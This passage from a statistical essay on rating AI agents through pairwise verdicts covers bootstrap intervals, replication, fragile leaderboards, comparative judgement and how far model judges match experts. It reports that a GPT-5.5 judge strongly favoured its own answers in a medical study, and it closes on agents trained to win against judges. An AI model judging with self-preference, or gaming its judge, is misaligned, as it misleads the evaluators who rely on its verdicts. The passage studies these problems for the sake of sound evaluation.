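Bailey calls the published figures mean final ratings, but how much luck a mean removes depends on what varied between the ratings being averaged. Averaging over many shuffled orders of the same verdicts removes the luck of the order but leaves the luck in the verdicts themselves, roughly the 17 points of the fitted rating. Averaging over independent repetitions, with new answers and new verdicts, divides the 53 points by the square root of the number of repetitions, so ten repetitions reduce them to 17 and a hundred to 5. If the mean is over separate ratings for the seven personas, the figure is about 20. In every case the agents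 and the questions stay the same.

### Resample the questions

The bootstrap is a common way to put a margin of error on a rating. The analyst draws comparisons at random from the real data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new data set is as large as the original. Some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the ratings, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bailey does this for the AlphaRank masses.

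Comparisons that share a question are not separate pieces of evidence, but a bootstrap that resamples single comparisons treats them as if they were. Bailey's question list has five entries each for justice, economics, strategy and cross-domain integration, plus a set on climate policy. Assume the total is 25. Suppose agent A always wins on 14 of the questions and always loses on the other 11, and each question comes up 40 times. A has then won 560 of 1,000 comparisons, or 56%. Resampling single comparisons gives an interval of about 53% to 59%, which looks like a modest but clear lead. But the 40 verdicts on each question only repeat the same result. Resampling 25 whole questions, each with all its comparisons, gives an interval of roughly 36% to 76%.

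Real verdicts aren't so uniform. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same question, and each of *Q* questions has *m* comparisons, the data are worth

*Qm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent comparisons. As *m* grows, this approaches *Q*/ρ and never passes it. With 25 questions and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 250, so no number of comparisons on that list could reliably tell a 55% win rate on questions of this kind from 50%. It would take at least 78 questions.

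*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt, together with all its judged pairs, as the independent unit. It then calculates confidence intervals for several kinds of ranking without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true.

Bailey draws conclusions about expertise in whole domains, and five questions are only a sample of each domain, which is a reason to resample the questions. Resampling them would be unnecessary for someone who cares about exactly those 25 questions. With so few questions, bootstrap intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

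Comparisons can share an answer as well as a question. If a judge compares one answer from an agent with answers from four rivals, and the agent's answer happens to be unusually good, the agent benefits in all four comparisons. Because a language model's answers are partly random, even two identical copies of a model can answer differently, and a judge may then prefer one. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) make the models share the same random numbers, in practice by running them from the same seed. Two identical copies then always write the same answer.

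On tests with known answers, sharing the randomness leaves the average difference between two models unchanged and needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate it. The saving arises because the variance of a difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and similar models with shared luck tend to succeed and fail together, which makes the last term larger. Pairwise judging is less straightforward. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared and separate randomness can produce different win rates there, and even different rankings of three or more models, however many samples anyone collects. So for judged comparisons this is a different measurement, and an evaluator has to decide which of the two is wanted.

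### One course of dialogue per condition

Someone who plans to use one of Bailey's saved agents only needs to know how good that agent is, and can find out by collecting more questions and verdicts. The same is true for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models that companies have already released. But Bailey's more general conclusion, that agents improve when they rewrite their personas based on discussion, is about a training method, so a researcher has to repeat the training to test it.

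As Bailey describes the experiment, the nine-topic programme ran once in each condition. A second run would not have gone the same way, because a chance difference in an early remark could have led to different reflections and edits. The Environmental Scientist that lost all three of its original priorities might have kept them in another run. The seven personas also don't count as seven runs, because they were all in the same conversation and learned from one another's statements.

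Suppose, for illustration, that luck of this sort shifts an agent's ability from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one run per condition, the gap between two conditions then has a standard deviation of 0.42 from this source alone, and adding comparisons would not reduce it. With five runs per condition, it falls to 0.19. So 200 comparisons on each of five runs are much better for judging the method than 1,000 comparisons on one run.

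Bailey's design does contain some replication, though the paper doesn't present it that way. Four pairs of conditions differ only in whether the agents could edit their personas, and no dialogue appears in more than one pair. Subtracting the published abilities gives four estimates of what context evolution adds:

| Model | Web search | Gain in ability from context evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | No | 0.85 |
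| Qwen3 | Yes | 1.15 |
| o4-mini | No | 0.29 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.44 |

All four gains are positive, and they average 0.68, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of decisive comparisons. If they count as four independent trials of one method, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.3, which just excludes zero and leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The corresponding gains for web search are −0.09 and 0.21 on Qwen3, and −0.06 and 0.09 on o4-mini, which is consistent with no effect.

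So the evidence for context evolution is stronger than a single run would provide, but the narrower findings don't have this support. For instance, the finding that memory alone did nothing for Qwen3 in the first tournament depends on one course of dialogue.

More runs would be feasible. One logged topic took about 70 minutes, so a run of nine topics would take ten or eleven hours if the others are similar. Five runs of each of the four learning conditions on one model would take a little over 200 hours of computing, and separate runs can be done in parallel.

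### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that removing a few votes from a large collection can change which model leads a Bradley-Terry ranking. They asked how few removals would be enough. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the ratings to check that the order changed.

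| Collection | Who judged | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

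In the two decisive Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and to a model that ranked 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 to rank first. Upsets have so much influence because each result pulls on a Bradley-Terry rating by the actual score minus the expected score. A model expected to win 95% of the time is pulled down by 0.95 when it loses, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

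Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and losing two at random would almost never change it. But the result does show that the top two models were practically level, so their order on the leaderboard meant nothing. Confidence intervals are the usual protection against reading too much into such an order, but they didn't fully solve the problem. In some of the collections, removing a small share of votes also changed rankings that allowed for bootstrap intervals, and a model that had been the sole leader no longer was.

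MT-bench held up much better. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully written and its human judges were experts. It also has only six models, so wider gaps between them may help explain the result. Replacing human judges with a language model made no consistent difference.

The formula for equal agents gives rough estimates for Bailey's second tournament. Removing about eight well-chosen verdicts out of 1,000 would close the 0.06 gap between memory alone and memory with web search. Closing the gap between the full agent and its baseline would require removing well over a hundred.

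### Choosing pairs that are worth judging

Comparing every pair of 20 agents takes 190 comparisons per question. Schemes that use fewer try to pair agents of similar strength, because those comparisons provide more information. If one agent wins with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the information in a verdict is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the two are equal. A comparison with a 95% favourite provides less than a fifth as much information as one between equals.

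A Swiss tournament pairs contestants at random in the first round and afterwards pairs those with the same number of wins. Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to add a new model to an existing ranking. Their method compares the new model with one near its estimated position, updates the estimate, and uses it to choose the next opponent, as in a binary search. In a ranking of 20 models this takes five opponents instead of 19, and the final ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as one from a full set of pairings. However, this shortcut depends on the models having a consistent order. If some of them beat each other in a cycle, the new model's final place could depend on which opponents it faced.

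AlphaRank at high α needs only the winner of each pair. To find it, Rowland and colleagues sample each pair until the confidence intervals show which side is better. Lopsided pairs finish quickly, so most of the budget goes to close ones. Frauen and colleagues instead fix the budget and choose which pairs to have judged so that the confidence intervals on the final scores are as narrow as possible.

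### What happened when schools tried it

Education researchers have for years assessed pupils' work without a mark scheme by using pairwise comparison, which they call comparative judgement. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial with 357 design and technology portfolios. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers at the schools involved, made 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the possible pairs. The first four rounds followed the Swiss system. After that, the software chose pairs in which it estimated the odds at about two to one. Judges found these pairs comfortable to compare, and each still gave 90% of the information that an evenly matched pair would give.

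The reported reliability of such exercises was remarkable. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a figure of 0.97. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

(variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

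It is meant to be the share of the spread in the estimated scores that comes from real differences between the essays. A value of 1 would mean the scores had no error.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, tested the statistic by simulation. With adaptive pairing, they got values above 0.8 even from random data.

Suppose all the essays are equally good and judges pick winners by tossing a coin. Some essays will win their first four comparisons by luck. If the software paired essays at random, those essays would then meet ordinary ones, lose half the time and drift back towards the average. Adaptive pairing mostly matches them with other early winners. They still lose half the time, but their ratings stay high because their opponents are also rated highly. Early losers are likewise compared mostly with other losers. Few comparisons link the two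 groups and could correct the mistake, so the estimates stay too far apart, and the formula treats the excess spread as real differences in quality.

Kimbell recounts how the company behind the software later modified its algorithm. According to Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, the company made the pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform in the field, stopped looking into an adaptive scheme of its own. Hamilton and Tawn think this caution sacrifices information, because adaptive pairing extracts more from each judgement. They think the estimates should be fixed instead of the pairing schedule.

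Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments of 100 essays with 20 comparisons each, under random and Swiss pairing, and tried four ways of pulling extreme estimates back towards the middle. All four worked well with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, only one substantially reduced the bias, and it wasn't the method in common use. The successful method treats each essay as if it had also won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other, which supplies the missing comparisons between strong and weak essays. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which removed most of the bias under either kind of pairing.

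No More Marking normally asks for 20 comparisons per essay. That can be enough because essays from a year group differ widely. Hamilton and Tawn use a standard deviation of 2 on the ability scale, which is a variance of 4. Twenty comparisons with evenly matched opponents give a squared standard error of about 0.2, so reliability could reach 4 / 4.2, or 0.95. The conditions in Bailey's first two tournaments have standard deviations of only about 0.5 and 0.4. With 20 comparisons per condition, the same calculation gives a reliability of around 0.5. Adding one very weak agent to the pool would raise reliability without making the comparison between the others more precise.

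A five-agent tournament doesn't need adaptive pairing, because every agent can meet every other. A large pool might, and its organisers would then need a check that doesn't rely on the rating model's own standard errors. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, note that researchers also widely use split-halves reliability. They divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's verdicts and check how well the scales agree. An evaluator of agents could divide the questions in the same way. High agreement would show that the ranking doesn't depend on a few odd questions, but not that it measures expertise.

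## Can the judge be trusted when nobody has the answer?

Bailey's ratings come from the verdicts of one model, GPT-4.1. Human judges agreed with it on 80% of the pairs they checked, and a second model, Qwen3-30b, agreed on 84%. When a question has no right answer, these figures measure only how often a judge's verdicts match those of other judges. Agreement with experts is useful to know about, but judges can also agree for reasons that have little to do with good judgement.

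### What 80% agreement means

The figure of 80% goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with those of human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, still cite it as evidence that strong judges agree with people over 80% of the time on general chat. But that figure leaves out ties. These are the results for the first question in each conversation:

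| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Raters disagree most about comparisons that at least one of them found too close to call, and leaving out ties removes these. If Bailey's 80% leaves out ties, GPT-4.1 agreed with people about as often as Zheng's human raters agreed with one another, but if it includes them, GPT-4.1 agreed with people considerably more often than those raters agreed with one another when ties were counted.

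A common way to allow for guessing is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If two verdicts are equally common, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6; with three, the kappa is 0.7. Kappa can still make a judge look more reliable than it is when one agent usually wins. GPT-4.1's verdicts imply that Bailey's full Qwen3 agent beats its baseline in 74% of decisive comparisons. Someone who always chose the full agent by recognising its style, without reading for content, would therefore agree with GPT-4.1 on 74% of those pairs.

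Disagreement among people also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose there is a consensus verdict on each pair, and each expert gives it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both give it or both miss it, so their agreement rate is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For an agreement rate of 81%, *q* is about 0.89, so a judge who always gave the consensus verdict would agree with a single expert only 89% of the time. When a judge agrees with one expert in 80% of cases, some of the disagreements in the other 20% are therefore the expert's mistakes.

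### Random mistakes and consistent tastes

Suppose experts would prefer agent A's answer to agent B's on 80% of questions, and the judge gets a random 20% of the comparisons wrong. The judge then picks A in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them. More generally, if ε is the judge's error rate, *p* is the true win rate and *p*′ is the one the judge reports,

*p*′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(*p* − 0.5)

As long as the judge's error rate ε is below one half, the better agent stays ahead, but by a smaller margin that takes more comparisons to detect. With ε at 20%, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and detecting the lead takes about 540 decisive comparisons instead of 190.

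A judge with a consistent taste is more dangerous. Suppose experts prefer A on 60% of questions, but B writes in a style that one judge likes, so this judge gives B the win in 30% of the cases where A's answer is better and never makes the opposite mistake. A second judge makes random mistakes:

| Judge | Errors when A is better | Errors when B is better | Agreement with experts | A's reported win rate |
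|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 20% | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| Taste for B's style | 30% | 0% | 82% | 42% |

The judge with the taste agrees with the experts slightly more often but still ranks the wrong agent first. A longer tournament would only narrow the margin of error around 42%.

If the judge and the experts disagree on a share *d* of the comparisons between two agents, the experts' win rate can differ from the judge's by at most *d*. Suppose *d* is 20% and there are no ties. In the worst case, where every disagreement favoured the full agent, the full Qwen3 agent's 74% win rate against its baseline would fall to 54%, which is still a win. The full o4-mini agent's 59% against the version with memory alone would fall to 39%, so a consistent preference in the judge could have reversed the order of those two agents.

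Even the first result is somewhat uncertain. Bailey's human judges saw at most 200 pairs, so the true rate of disagreement could be 25% or 26%, and it could be higher for some agents than for others. The worst case is unlikely, but overall agreement can't rule it out. That requires calculating each agent's win rate from the human verdicts alone and checking whether the order is the same. Such a bias might come from, for example, answer length or the judge's familiarity with its own prose.

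### Physicians and model judges

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave model judges and specialists the same test in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, in one week of June 2026. Each question went to a physician in the matching specialty, who saw two unnamed answers in random order. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, rating each pair for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

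The physicians put OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria. Feng and colleagues then had each of the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. They compared the resulting rankings with the physicians' by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems form six pairs, so across five criteria there are 30 chances to put two systems in the same order as the physicians did:

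| Judge | Average tau | Same order as the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |
| All three models as a jury | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |

Ordering the systems at random would get 15 of the 30 pairs right on average, and the GPT-5.5 judge got 12. Some of the physicians' own orderings were close. On accuracy, for example, Claude's wins minus losses came to −1.5% of its comparisons and Gemini's to −2.1%, which is no real difference. But close orderings alone can't explain GPT-5.5's score. A judge that puts the right system first on every criterion gets at least three of the six pairs right each time, or 15 across the five criteria. So on at least one criterion, GPT-5.5 did not rank first the system that the physicians clearly preferred. The researchers found that it strongly favoured its own answers, especially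 on accuracy and clinical utility.

Feng and colleagues say the model judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system and disagreed about the rest. The models also gave larger margins than the physicians did. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which included instructions to use the full scale and to declare a tie only when the models could not tell two answers apart.

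The physicians are an imperfect standard too. Two physicians rating the same pair agreed 74–77% of the time, but this counts ratings one step apart, such as "about equal" and "B is somewhat better", as agreement. By this measure, random choices among the five options would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. The researchers call most of these values moderate to high, which overstates the agreement.

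OpenEvidence also recruited and paid the physicians, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the evaluation. Those with an OpenEvidence account favoured it on accuracy by 34 percentage points, and those without one by 23. Regular users may recognise and like its style, so experts can also have consistent tastes.

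### Two tests on research ideas

Model judges have done better on proposals for AI research. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for research ideas that fit the existing literature but that current researchers are unlikely to think of. An automated pipeline developed the ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair.

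GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of the judgements and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. Five experts judged each pair, and a four-to-one split gives 60% agreement, so the typical result was a majority with at least one dissenter.

The formula for the consensus verdict explains how a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If two experts agree 58% of the time, each gives the consensus verdict about 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with individual experts about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.5 comes close at 68%. However, Artiles and colleagues tested only ten pairs, so their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 80%. At the lower end, the judge would give the consensus verdict only 60% of the time, less often than a typical expert.

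The second study, *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used marks instead of comparisons. It tested whether a condensed database of AI research helps agents propose new ideas. Three experts marked 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' marks correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's marks correlated with theirs at 0.59. The weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Agreement was lowest on soundness, for experts and models alike.

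A correlation can be turned into something closer to an agreement rate. If two sets of marks follow bell-shaped curves with correlation *r*, they put a random pair of ideas in the same order with probability

0.5 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This is 69% for the experts, 70% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison between Astra and the experts is fair if each correlation is with a single expert's marks. If Astra's correlation of 0.59 is instead with the average of three experts' marks, Astra is a little below expert level, because an average contains less noise and a fourth expert of the same quality would correlate with it at about 0.67.

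OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Experts from 44 occupations compared finished work, such as legal documents and spreadsheets, without knowing which came from a model and which from another expert. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI released the grader as experimental and did not use it to replace the experts. These figures are from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

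### Why a judge can pass one test and fail another

Artiles and colleagues count single verdicts, while Feng and colleagues compare rankings of whole systems. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a ranking but consistent tastes don't, so a judge could do well on single verdicts and badly on rankings.

A judge's consistent preferences also had more opportunity to distort the results in the medical study, because each judge compared its own answers with those of rival models. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, by contrast, one pipeline wrote all the reports. In the sample that experts marked for Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra generated every idea, including those from rival methods. Astra may well be biased toward its own ideas, but that could not have lowered its correlation with the experts much, because every idea in the sample was its own.

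The reader's knowledge also matters. A cardiologist comparing two answers about a drug knows things that neither answer mentions. Someone reading a proposal for an experiment nobody has run has less to go on beyond the text, which the model also has. Model judges might therefore come closest to experts on questions where the experts have the least to check an answer against. Artiles's experts agreed only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so matching them was an undemanding standard.

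The judges also worked under different conditions. Feng and colleagues set the models to think as little as possible before answering, whereas Liu and colleagues used a newer model at a very high reasoning setting. Stronger models made better judges in Liu and colleagues' test. With more time to think, GPT-6 Astra might also have ranked the medical systems as the physicians did.

Bailey's tournament partly resembles each of these studies. As in the studies of research ideas, agents with the same model competed against each other in the first two tournaments, and the judge, GPT-4.1, was not a contestant. But carbon policy has specialists who know how offset projects turn out in practice, as the physicians know their patients. GPT-4.1 is also much older than the judges in the 2026 studies. Their results are weak evidence of how well it judges carbon policy, and the best evidence remains the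 human check that Bailey ran.

### What repeated judging can reveal

Finding experts is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to measure a judge's errors from the verdicts alone. The simplest is to ask for the same comparison twice with the answers in the opposite order. If the judge errs at random at a rate ε each time, the two verdicts contradict each other with probability

2ε(1 − ε)

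If a judge has an error rate of 20% and its errors are independent, two verdicts on the same question will both be right 64% of the time, both be wrong 4% of the time, and contradict each other the remaining 32%. An evaluator who saw contradictions in 32% of verdict pairs could work backwards to the error rate without knowing any right answer.

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) builds on this idea. A model compares every pair in a set of *N* texts in both orders, and each text's score is its wins minus its losses, averaged over the two orders. A judge that made no mistakes would produce the scores *N* − 1, *N* − 3 and so on down to 1 − *N*. Random mistakes pull the scores towards the middle, and Li finds the error rate that best explains how far they have moved. A second version allows different error rates depending on whether the better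 text comes first or second, and needs repeated comparisons to separate them.

Li tried this on six models and five kinds of text, including advertising slogans, poems and paragraphs of invented words. The paragraphs of invented words probably have no correct ranking. The method assumes that a true order exists, but it detects only judgments that don't fit any consistent order, so it measures a judge's reliability and not its validity.

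Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to identify human experts in fields without right answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, proposed that an expert should at least treat different cases differently and the same case alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, named partly after the statistician William Cochran, is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

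Discrimination is the variance between a judge's ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose one judge gives four answers 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of ten, and a week later gives the same answers 7, 6, 5 and 2. Discrimination is 11 and inconsistency is 0.25, so the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is 44. Another judge gives the answers 7, 5, 6 and 4, and then 4, 6, 3 and 5. This judge's discrimination is 0.67 and inconsistency is 2.5, so the ratio is 0.27.

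The second judge's marks are almost useless, whatever the right answers are. The first judge's marks are reliable but may not be valid, so Weiss and Shanteau treat a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Testing language models requires a further precaution, because a model with its randomness turned off may give nearly identical replies to identical prompts, which would make its inconsistency close to zero and its ratio very large. A fairer test would change an irrelevant detail between the two ratings, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

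### Letting the verdicts show which judges are reliable

With several judges, a statistical model can compare them with one another. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge *k* a parameter γ<sub>*k*</sub> (gamma) for how sharply that judge distinguishes between agents:

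*P*(judge *k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−γ<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If A's ability is one unit higher than B's, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A judge with a γ of zero picks at random. The computer estimates the abilities and the γs together from the verdicts.

It can do this without right answers because the judges' log-odds should be proportional across pairs. If one judge prefers A to B and B to C at odds of 4 to 1, and another has the same preferences at odds of 2 to 1, the first judge's log-odds are twice as large on both pairs, so its γ is twice as large. Only the ratios between γs are meaningful, because doubling all the abilities and halving all the γs leaves every prediction the same.

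Changing the sign of every ability and every γ also leaves the predictions the same, so the data look identical whether the judges all tend to prefer the better answer or all tend to prefer the worse one. Xu, Tan and colleagues require γ to be positive, which assumes that every judge tends to prefer the better answer.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all verdicts alike, which distorts the gaps between agents. When the gap is one unit, the two judges above prefer A 75% of the time on average (log-odds of 1.11). When it is two units, they prefer A 86% of the time (log-odds of 1.79). In a model with a single curve, doubling the gap doubles the log-odds, but here they rise by only about 60%. In simulations, the ordinary model's confidence intervals missed the true abilities increasingly often as the data grew, because they kept narrowing around the wrong values. The judge-aware model's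 intervals contained the true abilities about 95% of the time, as intended.

On real data, the researchers had ten models judge Chatbot Arena answers from 20 language models. The judge-aware ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. They also note that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where most people at the time would have put it. But it leads the next model by only 0.728 to 0.725, with margins of error of about 0.2, so the two are effectively tied.

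Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a very similar model called BT-σ. It divides the ability gap by a judge's σ instead of multiplying it by γ, and it uses the probabilities judges attach to their preferences as well as the winners they pick. They tested it with eight small open models that judged news summaries and conversational replies, for which human scores already existed. On the summaries, the average rank correlation with the human scores was 0.494 with equally weighted judges and 0.505 with BT-σ. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. BT-σ is therefore useful mostly because an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which judge is best.

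The reliability BT-σ learned for each judge correlated at 0.72 with how well the judge matched the human scores, and at 0.90 with the judge's internal consistency, measured by how rarely its preferences formed a cycle. The method worked because the more consistent judges in these tests also tended to be the better ones, but that may not hold for every panel or subject.

### When the judges share a taste

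Suppose a whole panel of judges likes an agent for reasons unrelated to quality, and let *b* be the size of that extra liking on the ability scale. The probability that judge *k* prefers A then depends on

γ<sub>*k*</sub> [(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub>) − (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub>)]

The rating model can estimate only the sum of an agent's ability and any liking the judge has for the agent beyond what its ability merits, so no number of verdicts can separate the two. The model's ability estimate will be this sum, with narrow confidence intervals around it.

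A dissenting judge may not help. Suppose four model judges prefer B to A 73% of the time because they like its style, while a specialist prefers A 73% of the time. The rating model explains most of the data by putting B ahead. Since γ can't be negative, it then fits the specialist's verdicts best by treating them as coin tosses, so the one judge with the right preference gets a weight close to zero. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases have gone away. Adding judges isn't enough either, since the jury in the medical study did worse than two of its three members.

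*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out more generally what unlabelled judgements can establish when a judge marks answers one at a time. If there are only two possible marks, such as good and poor, the true ranking of agents can be recovered under two main conditions. The judge must be more likely to mark an answer good if it is good than if it is poor, and these two probabilities must be the same for every agent. For example, if a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of poor ones, an agent that gives good answers 60% of the time will have 60% of its answers approved, and an agent that gives them 50% of the time will have 55% approved. Other approval rates would give the same order, as long as the rate for good answers was higher.

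With three or more possible marks, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose the judge gives these marks:

| | Poor (1) | Middling (2) | Good (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, as marked | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Agent B, as marked | 30% | 36% | 34% | 2.04 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, B is better. But the judge might be marking a quarter of all middling answers as poor. Correcting for that gives different results from the same marks:

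| | Poor (1) | Middling (2) | Good (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, corrected | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Agent B, corrected | 18% | 48% | 34% | 2.16 |

Now A is better, and we can't tell from the marks which description of the judge is true. Vossler and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much the ranking depends on them.

A judged comparison without ties has only two outcomes, but the easier result also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every agent. A judge who favours one agent's style violates that requirement. The researchers address one case by not letting a model mark its own family's answers, which helps only if evaluators know where to expect favouritism.

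### Screening judges before asking experts

Some unfit judges can be ruled out without right answers, before experts spend time on them. DeShong and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this and try it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They first decide which qualities a model can sensibly mark. They then look for missing or constant marks, compare each candidate judge with established commercial judges and test whether it favours its own model family. Next, they check whether using a different judge would change the choice between the coaching models. Experts mark answers only after these checks, without seeing the judges' marks. A judge passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

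In their trial, two judges small enough to run on a local machine agreed with the commercial judges on six of seven qualities about as well as the commercial judges agreed with one another. The procedure also revealed that one coaching model's answers had been cut off and that one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. The researchers had not yet carried out the expert stage, and they say that judges may agree because they share a bias. Their rule for agreement is also lenient, because it keeps a judge unless the data show a clear difference, which a small sample rarely does.

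By this standard, Bailey's second judge, Qwen3-30b, tested whether the conclusions depended on GPT-4.1, and they mostly didn't. But Qwen3-30b also powered the agents in the first tournament, and its preferences may be similar to GPT-4.1's. That might explain why the two models agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4.1 agreed with the human judges. People may also be less consistent, and the human sample is too small to make much of the difference.

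### How many expert verdicts a judge can save

An evaluator can use some expert verdicts to correct the judge's results. Suppose a judge prefers A in 62% of 1,000 comparisons. Experts look at a random 200 of these and prefer A in 55%, while the judge preferred A in 61% of the same 200. The judge seems biased towards A by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 56%. This works even if nobody knows the cause of the bias, as long as the experts' sample is random. The corrected figure estimates what experts would prefer, so it includes any taste they share.

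The correction comes at a price, because its precision depends mainly on the small expert sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of the two sources, the number of expert verdicts needed falls only by a share of ρ². When each side wins half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one:

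| Agreement with experts | ρ | Expert verdicts saved |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a judge is no more accurate at marking a model's answers right or wrong than the model is at answering, no method of correcting the judge's marks can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most for the strongest models, since there may be no better model to judge them.

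Bailey's human judges saw about 200 of 1,000 comparisons. With 80% agreement, combining their verdicts with GPT-4.1's in this way would give about as much precision as 280 human verdicts. That is 28 for each of the ten pairs of conditions, with a margin of error of nearly ±19 percentage points. GPT-4.1's own 100 verdicts per pair have a margin of only about ±10 points, but that margin doesn't account for the model's biases.

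## What do judges reward besides expertise, and what happens when agents are trained to win?

A judge with a consistent bias can rank the wrong agent first, and more comparisons won't correct the error. Researchers look for such biases by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and recording how often the verdict changes. The results vary so much between judges that finding a bias in one model is only a reason to test for it in another.

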